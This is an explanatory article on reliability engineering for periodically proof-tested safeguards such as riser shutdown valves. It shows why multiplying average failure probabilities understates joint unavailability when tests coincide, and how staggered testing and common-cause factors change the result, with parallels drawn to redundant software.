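# Proof-test timing and the error in multiplying average failure probabilities

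## Why a periodically tested safeguard has an average failure probability

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms depend on safety equipment that sits idle most of the time, such as valves that should close in an emergency and switches that should stop a pump before a tank overflows. An idle device can break without anyone noticing, so operators test it at intervals. Reliability engineers describe its condition with one number, the probability that it is out of action, averaged over time. Plants usually have several safeguards against the same accident, and analysts commonly multiply the averages to estimate how often all of them will be out of action together. The accuracy of that estimate depends partly on when the tests take place, which the multiplication leaves out.

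### A valve that may be stuck

A riser is the pipe that connects an offshore platform to a pipeline on the seabed. UK law requires an emergency shutdown valve in every riser that is 40 mm or more in diameter and belongs to a major-hazard pipeline, so that the crew can cut the platform off from the oil or gas in the line. The valve stays open for months, and if it seizes in that position, the oil or gas flows as before.

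Goff (2016), in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, analysed operators' reports on about a hundred failures of these valves in British waters. In more than three-quarters of them, the valve had failed to close, or to close fast enough. Operators most often blamed corrosion (24 cases) and seizure or sticking (23 cases). Tests revealed roughly two-thirds of the failures, and in the other third the valve failed when it was needed.

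The valve is a protection layer, meaning a safeguard that should stop a hazardous event by itself if the others fail. A demand is an event that requires the layer to act. Some failures are obvious long before a demand. For example, a valve that closes unexpectedly interrupts production. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, classes such failures as safe. Built-in diagnostics detect some dangerous failures. The rest are hidden failures, which stay unnoticed until a test or a demand. Standards call them "dangerous undetected".

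IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, defines a proof test as a periodic test to detect dangerous hidden failures, so that a repair can bring the system back to "as new" or as near to it as is practical (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*). Proof testing a shutdown valve means closing it, timing the movement and checking for leaks. The test interval, τ, is the time between two proof tests of the same layer. The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of hidden failures per unit of time.

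Test records show how large these quantities are in practice. Goff estimated about 5,500 tests of British riser valves over seven years, with 68 failures, or 1.2%. The figure is rough because the valve count dated from 2003 and the failure reports had gaps. In the Norwegian regulator's longer series, the mean failure share in closure tests was 1.3% in 2025 and 2.0% since 2007, against an industry norm of 1% (Havtil, 2026). If every test leaves the valve as good as new, the share that fails the next test is close to λτ. A realistic and convenient example is therefore a valve with λτ = 0.02, which is tested once a year and has one hidden failure in fifty years on average.

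### The sawtooth curve and its average

Suppose that the crew has just tested this valve and found it working. The probability that it is down is now practically zero. With a constant failure rate, the probability that it is still working after a time t is e^(−λt), so the probability that it is down is

PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt, as long as λt is small.

Three months after the test, the valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.005. It reaches 0.01 after six months and 0.02 just before the next test. The crew then tests the valve again and repairs it if it is stuck, which returns the probability to zero. Over several years, the graph is a row of identical ramps, each ending in a vertical drop, which engineers call a sawtooth.

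Each valve is either stuck or working, so a value of 1% on the curve means that about 1% of a population of such valves are stuck. Of a thousand valves all tested on 1 January, about five are stuck at the end of March and about twenty at the end of December, though nobody knows which ones.

The average height of the sawtooth is the average over one tooth:

PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = (1/τ) · (λτ²/2) = λτ/2.

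The same result follows without calculus. The valve fails during the interval with probability λτ. The failure is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so a valve that fails is down for half the interval on average. The average failure probability is therefore half of λτ. For the example valve, λτ is 0.02, so the average is 0.01.

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand interpret this number as both the average probability that the layer cannot respond to a demand and the mean fraction of time that the layer is down. For the example valve, that fraction is equivalent to about 88 hours a year, but the valve is actually down for about six months in one year out of fifty and has no downtime in the others. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a similar component, with 2 failures per million hours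 and a yearly test, goes about 56 test intervals before its first failure. A plant with 25 of these components would find a failed one roughly every second year.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a range of average failure probabilities. These ranges apply to a complete safety function that rarely has to act.

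| Safety integrity level | Average failure probability | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example valve is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A complete function also needs a sensor and a logic unit, and it fails if any of the three fails. Their small failure probabilities therefore add up, which would put a function using this valve in SIL 1.

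An operator can move a function between SIL bands by changing only the test interval. Green and Bell give the example of a function with 1.6 hidden failures per million hours. If it is tested every year, its average failure probability is 0.007, which is in SIL 2. If it is tested every two years, the probability doubles to 0.014 and the function drops to SIL 1. At ten years, the probability reaches 0.07.

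### What has to hold for λτ/2

The failure rate is assumed constant for convenience, which implies that a working valve with twenty years of service is exactly as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. The accepted model still uses this assumption. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group for functional safety, calls it a useful approximation but warns that the rates of similar components often differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. In Goff's survey, the largest group of failed valves was 20 to 24 years old. This may be due to ageing, or it may only reflect that most British platforms are over 20 years old.

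The approximation λτ/2 also requires λτ to be small, and Green and Bell put the limit at 0.1. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), which gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01 for the example valve and 0.048 instead of 0.05 at the limit. For Green and Bell's ten-year figure, λτ is 0.14, slightly above the limit, and the exact average is 0.067. In all these cases λτ/2 is slightly too high, so the error is on the safe side, and it is very small compared with the uncertainty in λ.

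A perfect test, which reveals every hidden failure and leaves the layer as good as new, is a harder condition to meet. HSE lists ordinary reasons why tests fall short. For example, testing a powder canister for suppressing explosions would destroy it, and operators cannot test some components in the usual way while the plant is running. Failures that the test misses remain, so the sawtooth no longer returns to zero.

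A test can also cause a failure. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a petrol tank had a level gauge and, above it, an independent switch that was meant to shut off the inflow if the tank became too full. The switch had a check lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, reports that the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After the periodic tests they left the lever unsecured, either already in the inoperable position or free to fall into it. On 11 December 2005 the gauge stuck, the switch did not shut off the inflow, and petrol ran out of the roof vents until the vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. For a switch left inoperable by a test, the sawtooth curve of failure probability starts near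 one after the test instead of near zero.

The formula λτ/2 is also accurate only if repair is quick or the plant stops during it. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a downhole safety valve in a subsea well, with 8 failures per million hours, a test every six months and a month's wait for the rig that can replace it. Undetected failures contribute λτ/2, or about 0.0175, to the valve's average failure probability. If the well keeps producing during the wait for repair, that wait adds 0.0058, a third as much again.

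Finally, a plain average over time is the right figure only if a demand is equally likely to arrive at any point between two tests. If demands come mostly at restart, just after the annual test, the relevant probability is close to zero. If they come mostly at the end of the interval, it is close to 0.02, twice the average. Demands should also be rare, because each one also tests the safeguard. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the measure for functions that face less than one demand a year.

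### Multiplying the layers

Analysts use average failure probabilities mostly in layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified risk calculation that the Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed in the 1990s. The analyst starts from an initiating event, a fault or mistake that would lead to the accident if nothing intervened, and multiplies its yearly frequency by the average failure probability of each protection layer. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) illustrates the method with a fuel depot much like Buncefield. Operators fill tanks 50 times a year and open the route to the wrong tank once in 200 times, which makes 0.25 such mistakes a year. The analyst may assign the high-level alarm a failure probability no lower than 0.1. If the tank also has an automatic shut-off with an average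 failure probability of, say, 0.01, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00025 overfills a year from this cause, or one in 4,000 years. The analyst adds up the results for all the initiating events and compares the total with a target frequency. If the total exceeds the target, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

Failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers are independent, and the method's rules require each layer to be independent of the other layers and of the initiating event. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), presents these rules as a guard against dependent failures. In Chambers's depot, the high-level alarm reads the same gauge that the operators use to control filling. If a stuck gauge starts the overfill, the alarm will not work either, so it gets no credit.

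Components can also depend on each other in less visible ways than sharing a gauge. Two valves from the same batch may corrode at the same weld, or one technician may reassemble both wrongly. A common-cause failure occurs when several components or layers fail from one shared cause. Analysts usually allow for it with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its partners. This splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ. The analyst then treats the common part as a single extra component whose failure disables all the others, with an average failure probability of βλτ/2.

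Even a modest β accounts for most of the result. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) calculates the average failure probability of a pair of shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow, with yearly tests and a β of 10%. The result is 0.00105, of which βλτ/2 contributes about 0.0009.

Multiplying average failure probabilities can give the wrong answer even when an analyst has accounted for the common part separately and the remaining failures are independent. Independence justifies multiplying the two layers' failure probabilities at any given moment, but the accident depends on the joint unavailability, the fraction of time in which all the layers are down at once. This is the average over time of the product λ₁t × λ₂t, not the product of the two averages. For two layers like the example valve, each with an average of 0.01, the product of the averages is 0.01 × 0.01 =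 0.0001. The 61508 Association warns that the true figure is higher for components tested at the same time, by a third for two single-component layers.

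## Why the product of averages is too low when tests coincide

The extra third comes entirely from the timing of the tests. Suppose a pipeline has two shutdown valves in series, either of which can stop the flow, and the crew tests both every year on 1 January. Like the example valve, each has λτ = 0.02 and an average failure probability of 0.01. To isolate the effect of timing, assume also that the valves have no common cause of failure, so β is zero.

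### Two valves tested on the same day

A rough calculation shows the error. Each valve's failure probability averages 0.005 in the first half of the year and 0.015 in the second. If each valve's probability were constant within each half, the probability that both valves are stuck would be 0.000025 in the first half and 0.000225 in the second. The average of these is 0.000125, which is 25% more than the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the yearly averages. Splitting the year into four quarters raises the figure to 0.000131, and finer divisions bring it closer to 0.000133.

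Calculus gives the limit directly. For two layers with failure rates λ₁ and λ₂, the joint unavailability is the average of the product:

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ₁t · λ₂t dt = λ₁λ₂τ²/3.

The product of the averages is

(λ₁τ/2) · (λ₂τ/2) = λ₁λ₂τ²/4.

Dividing the average of the product by the product of the averages gives 4/3. The failure rates and the test interval cancel, so the ratio doesn't depend on how reliable the valves are, how often they are tested, or whether the two layers have similar failure rates.

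We can also derive the 3 without integrating. Both valves fail in the same year with probability 0.02 × 0.02, which is once in 2,500 years. Each failure is equally likely to fall at any point in the year, and two points placed at random on a line divide it, on average, into three equal parts. The later failure therefore happens at the end of August on average, and both valves are stuck for the remaining four months. Four months in 2,500 years is a fraction of 0.000133. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0001, which would mean that the valves are stuck together for only three months. Lundteigen and Rausand apply the same reasoning to a group of three components that fails when two of them are down. They find that the group, when it fails, is down for the last third of the interval.

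The product of averages gives 53 minutes of downtime a year, but the correct figure is 70. Adding the second valve still reduces the unavailability by a factor of 75, though the analyst expected a factor of 100.

The ratio of 4/3 depends on the straight-line approximation λt. With the exact exponential curve, the ratio is 1.331 for the example valves and 1.322 when λτ is 0.1, the usual limit for the approximation. The straight line slightly overstates the probability of failure, whereas multiplying the averages understates it and makes the plant look safer than it is.

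### Three or more layers

For n layers with the same failure rate, the joint unavailability is

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)ⁿ dt = (λτ)ⁿ/(n + 1),

while the product of the averages is (λτ/2)ⁿ, or (λτ)ⁿ/2ⁿ. The ratio between them is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which the 61508 Association calls a degradation factor. The argument with random points on a line gives the same result: n failures divide the year into n + 1 parts of equal average length, and all the layers are down together only in the last part.

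The table applies the formula to layers like the example valve, all tested on the same day.

| Layers | Product of the averages | Joint unavailability | Ratio | Joint probability just before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 | 8 in a million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.2 in 100 million | 3.2 | 16 in 100 million |
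| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.3 in 10 billion | 5.3 | 32 in 10 billion |

Each additional layer helps less than its average failure probability suggests. A third valve reduces the joint unavailability by a factor of 67 and a fourth by a factor of 62.5, whereas an analyst would credit each with a factor of 100 based on its average of 0.01. The extra valve matters only when all the others are stuck, which happens mostly late in the year, when the extra valve is itself more likely to be stuck.

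If the failure rates differ, the product λ₁λ₂…λₙ replaces λⁿ in both expressions and the ratio stays the same. Lundteigen and Rausand derive this in *Calculation of PFD using FTA* for fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. (One of their slides gives the ratio for two components as 3/4, but their formulas give 4/3.) The correction applies separately to each combination of failures that is just enough to cause the accident. For example, a shutdown function with three pressure sensors may fail if any two of them are down, so there are three such combinations. With sensors like the example valve, multiplying averages gives 3 in 10,000, and the correct figure is 4 in 10,000.

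Lundteigen and Rausand also write that most fault-tree programs average each component's failure probability before multiplying. They cite no survey of programs, so "most" is their judgement as teachers of the subject. An analyst who uses such a program can make the error without choosing to multiply averages.

### The months before the test

Relative to its average, the joint probability changes more during the year than the failure probability of either valve. Just before the test, each valve is at 0.02, twice its average, so the probability that both are stuck is 0.0004, four times the product of the averages. For three valves, the joint probability at that point is eight times the product. MathPages' *Average Product of Sawtooth Functions* points out that the average joint probability for layers tested together is a third of its peak for two layers, a quarter for three and a fifth for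 four.

In the first six months, the product of the averages is too high. At the end of March, the true probability for two valves is 0.000025, a quarter of the analyst's figure of 0.0001. It reaches 0.0001 at the end of June and keeps rising, so seven-eighths of the joint downtime falls in the second half of the year, and 58% falls in the last three months. With three valves, 68% falls in the last three months.

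When tests coincide, the timing of demands matters more for two layers than for one. If dangerous events come mostly just before the annual test, the probability that both of a plant's valves have failed when needed is about four times the product its analysts calculated, and multiplying that product by 4/3 corrects only a small part of the error.

### Covariance over time

The error has a general form that applies to any two layers, whatever the shape of their curves. Write each layer's failure probability as its yearly average plus a deviation that changes with time:

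P₁(t) = m₁ + d₁(t) and P₂(t) = m₂ + d₂(t).

Multiplying them gives m₁m₂ + m₁d₂ + m₂d₁ + d₁d₂. Over a whole year the deviations of each layer cancel out, so the two middle terms average to zero. What remains is the product of the averages plus the average of d₁d₂, which statisticians call the covariance:

average of P₁P₂ = m₁m₂ + Cov(P₁, P₂).

The covariance is positive if the two layers' failure probabilities tend to be above their averages at the same times, as they always are with coincident testing. Both valves' failure probabilities start the year 0.01 below their averages, reach them at the end of June and finish 0.01 above. The deviations have the same sign in each half of the year, so their product is positive in both. The average of that product is λ₁λ₂τ²/12, or 0.000033 in the example. Adding it to the product of the averages, 0.0001, gives 0.000133 again.

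Dividing the identity by m₁m₂ turns it into a ratio:

joint unavailability ÷ product of the averages = 1 + ρ·c₁·c₂.

Here ρ is the correlation over time between the two layers' failure probabilities, and c is the standard deviation of each layer's failure probability divided by its mean. A sawtooth that rises from zero to λτ has a mean of λτ/2 and a standard deviation of λτ/√12, so c is 1/√3, or about 0.58. When the tests coincide, ρ is 1 and the ratio is 1 + 1/3.

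The formula shows that if one layer's failure probability is constant, its c is zero and the product of the averages is correct, whatever the other layer's test dates. For example, if an operator misses one alarm in ten all year round, multiplying this 0.1 by the valve's 0.01 is correct. The product is also correct if both layers vary but ρ is zero. Moving one valve's test to another date lowers ρ and can make it negative, which is why staggered testing helps. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the true average for two sawtooth layers with the same interval is at most 4/3 of the product.

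The figures for more layers arise in the same way, with each pair of layers adding 1/3. Three layers form three pairs, which gives 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. Four layers form six pairs, which gives 1 + 6 × 1/3 = 3, and the average product of all four deviations adds 0.2, for a total of 3.2.

### Independent on any date, dependent over the year

On any given date, the state of one valve has no bearing on the state of the other. Over the year as a whole, however, their states are correlated, so the valves are down together more often than they would be if they were independent throughout the year.

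If a million pipelines each had a pair of these valves, both tested on 1 January, 0.5% of the valves would be stuck at the end of March, and about 25 pipelines would have both valves stuck. The figures would be 1% and 100 pipelines at the end of June, 1.5% and 225 at the end of September, and 2% and 400 at the end of December. On each date, multiplying that day's share of stuck valves by itself gives the correct number of pipelines with both valves stuck. That number averages 133 over the year. But averaging the share of stuck valves first gives 1%, and multiplying 1% by 1% gives only 100 pipelines in a million.

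The valves' conditions are dependent when the date is unknown. Suppose an undated inspector's report records that valve A was stuck on a day picked at random. Stuck valves are more common late in the year, so the report was probably written then. On average, two-thirds of the interval had passed, which raises the best estimate of the probability that valve B is stuck from 0.01 to 0.0133. If the date turns out to be 30 September, the estimate becomes 0.015 whether or not valve A was stuck, because valve A's condition was useful only as a clue to the date.

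The valves are conditionally independent given the date, but not unconditionally. Littlewood and Rushby (2009) note in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that one kind of independence does not in general imply the other.

An average failure probability of 0.01 is the probability that a valve is stuck at a moment chosen at random from the year. Multiplying two such averages gives the probability that valve A is stuck at one random moment and valve B is stuck at another, chosen separately. An accident needs both valves to be stuck at the same moment, so the analyst has to multiply the two probabilities at each moment and then average the products. Layer-of-protection analysis allows multiplication for independent layers, and these valves meet that condition better than almost any real pair would, but their independence only justifies multiplying their probabilities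 at the same moment.

The objection holds for failures that do not build up between tests. If built-in diagnostics detect a failure at once and a repair takes a few hours, the probability that the component is down is small and constant, so its average equals its value at every moment. In the 61508 Association's formulas, the joint probability for several components is the single-component probability raised to a power when diagnostics detect the failures. For hidden failures, that power is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the test regime.

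Nor is the effect a kind of common-cause failure, although both make layers fail together more often. Nothing physical connects the two valves in the example. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for a pair of identical components tested at the same time keeps the effects apart:

((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The first term has a 3 where the product of averages would have a 4, because the tests fall on the same dates. The second term is the common-cause part. It disappears if β is zero, but the 3 remains. Changing the test dates does nothing to prevent corrosion from a bad batch of steel, though it may change how soon the crew finds it. In their lectures on block diagrams, Lundteigen and Rausand describe the dependency that staggering reduces as one "caused by the testing".

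### The same algebra in software

Software reliability researchers found the same identity when they asked whether several programs are safer than one. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the programs vote on each result. Even if the teams never talk to each other, the programs' failures may not be independent, so multiplying their failure probabilities may give the wrong answer.

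Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed at NASA why this fails. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have been given the task. For each possible input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would give a wrong answer. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², because the teams work separately. But a user cares about the average over all the inputs that occur in practice, and this average is

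average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Inputs replace dates here, and the proportion θ replaces the sawtooth. A variance replaces the covariance because both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for both, just as two identical valves tested together follow the same curve.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 that multiplication would give. They also proved that the programs in their model fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. They argue that anyone who multiplies the programs' failure probabilities is implicitly assuming a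 constant θ, which they thought unlikely in most applications. Likewise, multiplying the average failure probabilities of two valves with coincident tests gives the right answer only if those probabilities are constant over time.

The error can be much larger than it is for the valves. Lacking data, Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution of θ that they considered plausible. Every programmer gets 98.98% of the inputs right, up to a tenth of programmers fail on a few inputs, and the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. The standard deviation of θ is about twelve times its mean, compared with 0.58 times for the sawtooth. By the formula 1 + ρ·c₁·c₂, two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as the product suggests, compared with 1.33 times for the valves. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that majority voting would need seventeen programs to bring the failure probability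 below one in a billion, whereas assuming independence gives five. These numbers depend on the invented distribution, but they show how large the error can become when most of the risk comes from a few rare conditions. A sawtooth rises steadily from zero, which limits its relative variation.

Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programs from one population, so the inputs that were difficult for one program were difficult for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, which gives each program its own difficulty function. The excess over the product then becomes a covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), as for two layers with different curves. The covariance is smaller if the methods have different weaknesses. It is negative if the inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, and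 the pair then does better than independent programs would.

Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual, positive case with two programs. If one program fails on a randomly selected demand, the demand is probably a difficult one, so the other program is now more likely to fail too. In the same way, the undated report about valve A makes a late date more likely. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, this does not justify claiming that they fail together only once in a million. They add that experiments with separately written programs have repeatedly failed to support the assumption of independence, although using two programs can still be much better than using one.

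The model also applies to hardware. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) studied a nuclear reactor with two protection channels, either of which can deal with an emergency. Both channels are more likely to fail in some types of emergency because those types need more equipment to work. The analyst multiplies the two channels' failure probabilities for each type, weights each product by how often that type occurs, and adds up the results. The calculation for the two valves is the same sum, with days of the year in place of types of emergency.

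Bishop and colleagues asked how large the error could be if one channel contained software and nobody knew which emergencies it handled badly. Their worst case assigns as much as possible of the software's failure probability to the type of emergency on which the other channel is weakest, then to the next weakest, until none is left. The same reasoning gives a limit for a valve paired with another layer when an analyst knows only that the layer is down 1% of the time. In the worst case, that 1% falls in the last few days before the valve's test, when the valve's unavailability is almost 0.02. The joint unavailability is then just under 0.0002, or twice the product of the averages. This factor of two is higher than 4/3 because the layer's unavailability need not follow a sawtooth.

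Such limits are useful mainly where the variation is unknown, as it usually is with software. Bishop and colleagues could estimate the hardware's failure probability for each of fewer than twenty types of emergency, but they had only an overall figure for the software. With proof testing, the test dates and failure rates determine the whole curve for each layer, so an engineer can calculate the covariance instead of bounding it. The operator can also change the covariance by testing the valves on different days.

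## How staggered testing changes the joint failure probability

Suppose the crew still tests valve A on 1 January but moves valve B's test to 1 July. Each valve still gets one test a year and has an average failure probability of 0.01. From January to June, valve A's failure probability climbs from 0 to 0.01 while valve B's climbs from 0.01 to 0.02. From July to December, the two ranges are swapped. Engineers call this staggered testing, which means that all the layers have the same test interval and their tests are evenly spaced.

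In each half-year, one valve's failure probability averages 0.005 and the other's averages 0.015, so multiplying them gives a quick estimate of 0.000075 for the joint probability. The true figure is slightly higher, 0.000083, because both probabilities still rise together between tests. That is 44 minutes of joint downtime a year, compared with 70 minutes when the tests coincide. Multiplying the yearly averages gives 53 minutes in both cases, so the analyst's estimate is too low when the tests coincide and too high when they are staggered.

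### The formula for any offset

The offset, a, is the delay between the two tests as a fraction of the test interval. If the crew tests valve A at time 0 and valve B at time aτ, valve A's failure probability is λ₁t. Valve B's previous test was (1 − a)τ before valve A's, so its failure probability is λ₂(t + (1 − a)τ) until its own test and λ₂(t − aτ) afterwards. Multiplying the two probabilities at each moment and averaging over the interval gives

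(λ₁λ₂/τ) · [∫₀^τ t² dt + (1 − a)τ ∫₀^(aτ) t dt − aτ ∫_(aτ)^τ t dt].

The first term in the brackets is τ³/3, as with coincident tests. The other two add up to −a(1 − a)τ³/2. Therefore

joint unavailability = λ₁λ₂τ² · [1/3 − a(1 − a)/2].

Dividing by the product of the averages, λ₁λ₂τ²/4, gives a ratio of 4/3 − 2a(1 − a). As before, the failure rates cancel. The table shows the result for the two example valves.

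| Delay between the tests | Joint unavailability | Ratio to the product of averages | Highest joint probability in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.0 in 10,000 |
| 1 month | 1.18 in 10,000 | 1.18 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 2½ months | 1.00 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| 3 months | 0.96 in 10,000 | 0.96 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 6 months | 0.83 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 2.0 in 10,000 |

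At an offset of one half, the expression in brackets is 5/24 and the ratio is 5/6. The product is exact when a(1 − a) equals 1/6, at offsets of about 21% and 79%. Between those two points it overstates the joint unavailability, so multiplying the averages is conservative. A three-month delay brings three-quarters of the benefit of a six-month one, so the test dates don't have to be precise.

Moving one test by an offset a changes the correlation ρ between the two curves from 1 to 1 − 6a(1 − a). The lowest value of ρ is −1/2, at an offset of one half. Two sawtooth curves with the same interval can't be perfect opposites, because both spend nearly all their time rising, so staggering can't push the ratio below 5/6.

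An analyst who doesn't know the test dates might treat every offset as equally likely. Then a(1 − a) averages 1/6, and the expected joint unavailability equals the product of the averages. This is only a weak justification for multiplying, because maintenance planners have good reasons to group jobs together. If a plant tests both valves on the same day, its joint unavailability is 4/3 of the product for as long as it keeps that schedule.

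### More layers, and lower peaks

Staggering reduces the peak more than the average. With coincident tests, the joint failure probability for two valves reaches (λτ)² just before the test. With staggered tests, when one valve is due for a test, the other is only halfway through its interval, so the peak is half as high. If dangerous events come mostly just before the January test, staggering means the analyst's product is too low by a factor of two instead of four.

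For three layers with tests four months apart, the joint failure pattern repeats every τ/3. Its average is

(3/τ) ∫₀^(τ/3) λt · (λt + λτ/3) · (λt + 2λτ/3) dt = (λτ)³/12.

The product of the averages is (λτ)³/8, so the ratio is 2/3 with staggered tests. With coincident tests it would be 2. The gap between the two ratios widens with each further layer. The 61508 Association derives the staggered factors in the second column below, and the other columns follow from the same algebra.

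| Layers | Staggered average ÷ product of averages | Staggered average ÷ coincident average | Staggered peak ÷ coincident peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Groups that need more than one working component benefit less from staggered testing. The three pressure sensors fail as a group when any two are down. Testing them in rotation offsets each pair by one third or two thirds of the test interval, so each pair's joint failure probability is 8/9 of the product of the two sensors' averages. The total for the group is 2.7 in 10,000, compared with 4 in 10,000 when the tests coincide.

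### How often both valves fail, and for how long

Two valves fail together just as often with staggered tests as with coincident ones. A joint failure begins when one valve fails while the other is already stuck. Over one test interval τ, valve A fails λ₁τ times on average, and valve B is stuck for an average fraction λ₂τ/2 of the time, so A fails while B is stuck λ₁λ₂τ²/2 times on average. B fails while A is stuck equally often. The expected number of joint failures per interval is therefore λ₁λ₂τ², or (λτ)² for identical valves. This number depends only on each valve's failure rate and the average fraction of time it is stuck, which staggering the tests doesn't change.

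The example valves have one joint failure per 2,500 years, whether they are tested together or at staggered times. Staggering reduces the mean length of a joint failure from τ/3 to 5τ/24, or from four months to two and a half, because a test of either valve ends it.

Staggering prevents a smaller share of accidents when demands are frequent. If demands are rare, the chance that one arrives during a joint failure is proportional to the failure's length, and staggering prevents 37.5% of the accidents. Suppose demands instead arrive at random, once a month on average, and nobody notices a single stuck valve as long as the other one works. A demand then arrives in about 85% of the joint failures with coincident tests and in 78% with staggered tests. Staggering prevents only about 8% of the accidents in this case, because even the shorter joint failures usually last long enough for a demand to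 arrive.

With three or more layers, staggering also makes joint failures rarer, because when one layer fails, the others are less likely to all be down already. For three layers, the number of joint failures falls by a third and their mean duration halves, from τ/4 to τ/8.

### Failures with a shared cause

Staggered tests also reveal shared failures sooner. With coincident tests, a shared failure goes undetected for six months on average. With staggered tests, the crew tests one of the valves every six months, and either test reveals the failure, so the average falls to three months. The contribution of shared failures to the joint failure probability therefore falls from βλτ/2 to βλτ/4. For any offset a, it is βλτ · [1/2 − a(1 − a)], so a partial offset brings part of the benefit here too.

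With λτ = 0.02, coincident testing gives a joint unavailability of 1.2 in 10,000 from independent failures and 5 in 10,000 from shared ones, for a total of 6.2 in 10,000. Staggered testing reduces these to 0.75 and 2.5, for a total of about 3.3 in 10,000. Shared failures account for 85% of the improvement. For a pair of similar valves, the main reason to stagger the tests is to find shared failures sooner, and the sawtooth effect is secondary.

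When one component fails its test, the usual advice is to check all the others immediately. The 61508 Association states that this reduces the common-cause effect by a factor of N for a system with N channels (parallel sets of equipment). In the two-valve model, most of the reduction would happen without the check, because repairing valve A alone restores the protection. Valve B would stay stuck for another six months, but that adds less than 1% to the joint unavailability. The check matters more where several components must work at once, and where a shared cause makes components fail weeks apart instead of on the same day.

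Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2023), in *A Reflection on Time and Parameters in Common Mode/Cause Failures*, examined how nuclear risk models treat this benefit. When tests are evenly spaced, a shared failure of all m components is about m times less likely to be present. But a common formula for staggered tests also assumes even spacing for smaller groups. In their example, three components are each tested every 600 hours. The formula assumes that tests of components A and B alternate every 300 hours, but the real gaps are 200 and 400 hours. By the expression above, a failure shared by A and B then lasts 167 hours on average instead of 150, so the formula underestimates the probability of this failure by 10%.

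The three engineers propose a simpler method, in which the analyst calculates the probability of a shared failure as if the tests coincided, then divides it by the number of evenly spaced tests that would reveal the failure. They consider it sufficient to adjust only the probability that all the components fail at once, since this usually dominates the result. Vaurio (2003), in *Common cause failure probabilities in standby safety system fault tree analysis*, had used a more exact method, deriving probabilities that account for both test intervals and staggering, so that a single calculation gives the correct average.

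All these methods assume that if one component passes its test, no shared failure that includes it is present. Bäckström and colleagues warn that analysts may take undeserved credit for testing if this assumption is wrong. For example, two valves from the same batch may corrode at the same weld but at different speeds, so a test in which valve A closes properly gives little information about valve B.

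Uncertainty about β may also be larger than the benefit of staggering. Bäckström and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of failure events involve two components, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.8%. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of twelve, whereas staggering the tests of two components changes the common part by a factor of two. That factor of two applies whatever the value of β, but the uncertainty limits how accurately anyone can predict the result.

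### When diagnostics or incomplete tests reduce the benefit

Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013), in *IEC 61508*, a paper named after the standard, used fault-tree software from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to find out when staggered testing is worthwhile. They compared it with sequential testing, in which the crew tests the components one after another on the same occasion. The components had a dangerous failure rate of 5 per million hours and were tested every six months.

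For two components with no shared failures, staggering reduced the average joint unavailability from 1.62 to 1.02 in 10,000, or by 37%, and halved the peak. The average fell by 68% for three components and by 84% for four. With a β of 5%, the average for two components fell from 6.9 to 3.6 in 10,000. These results agree closely with the formulas above, as expected, because the software solves the same model.

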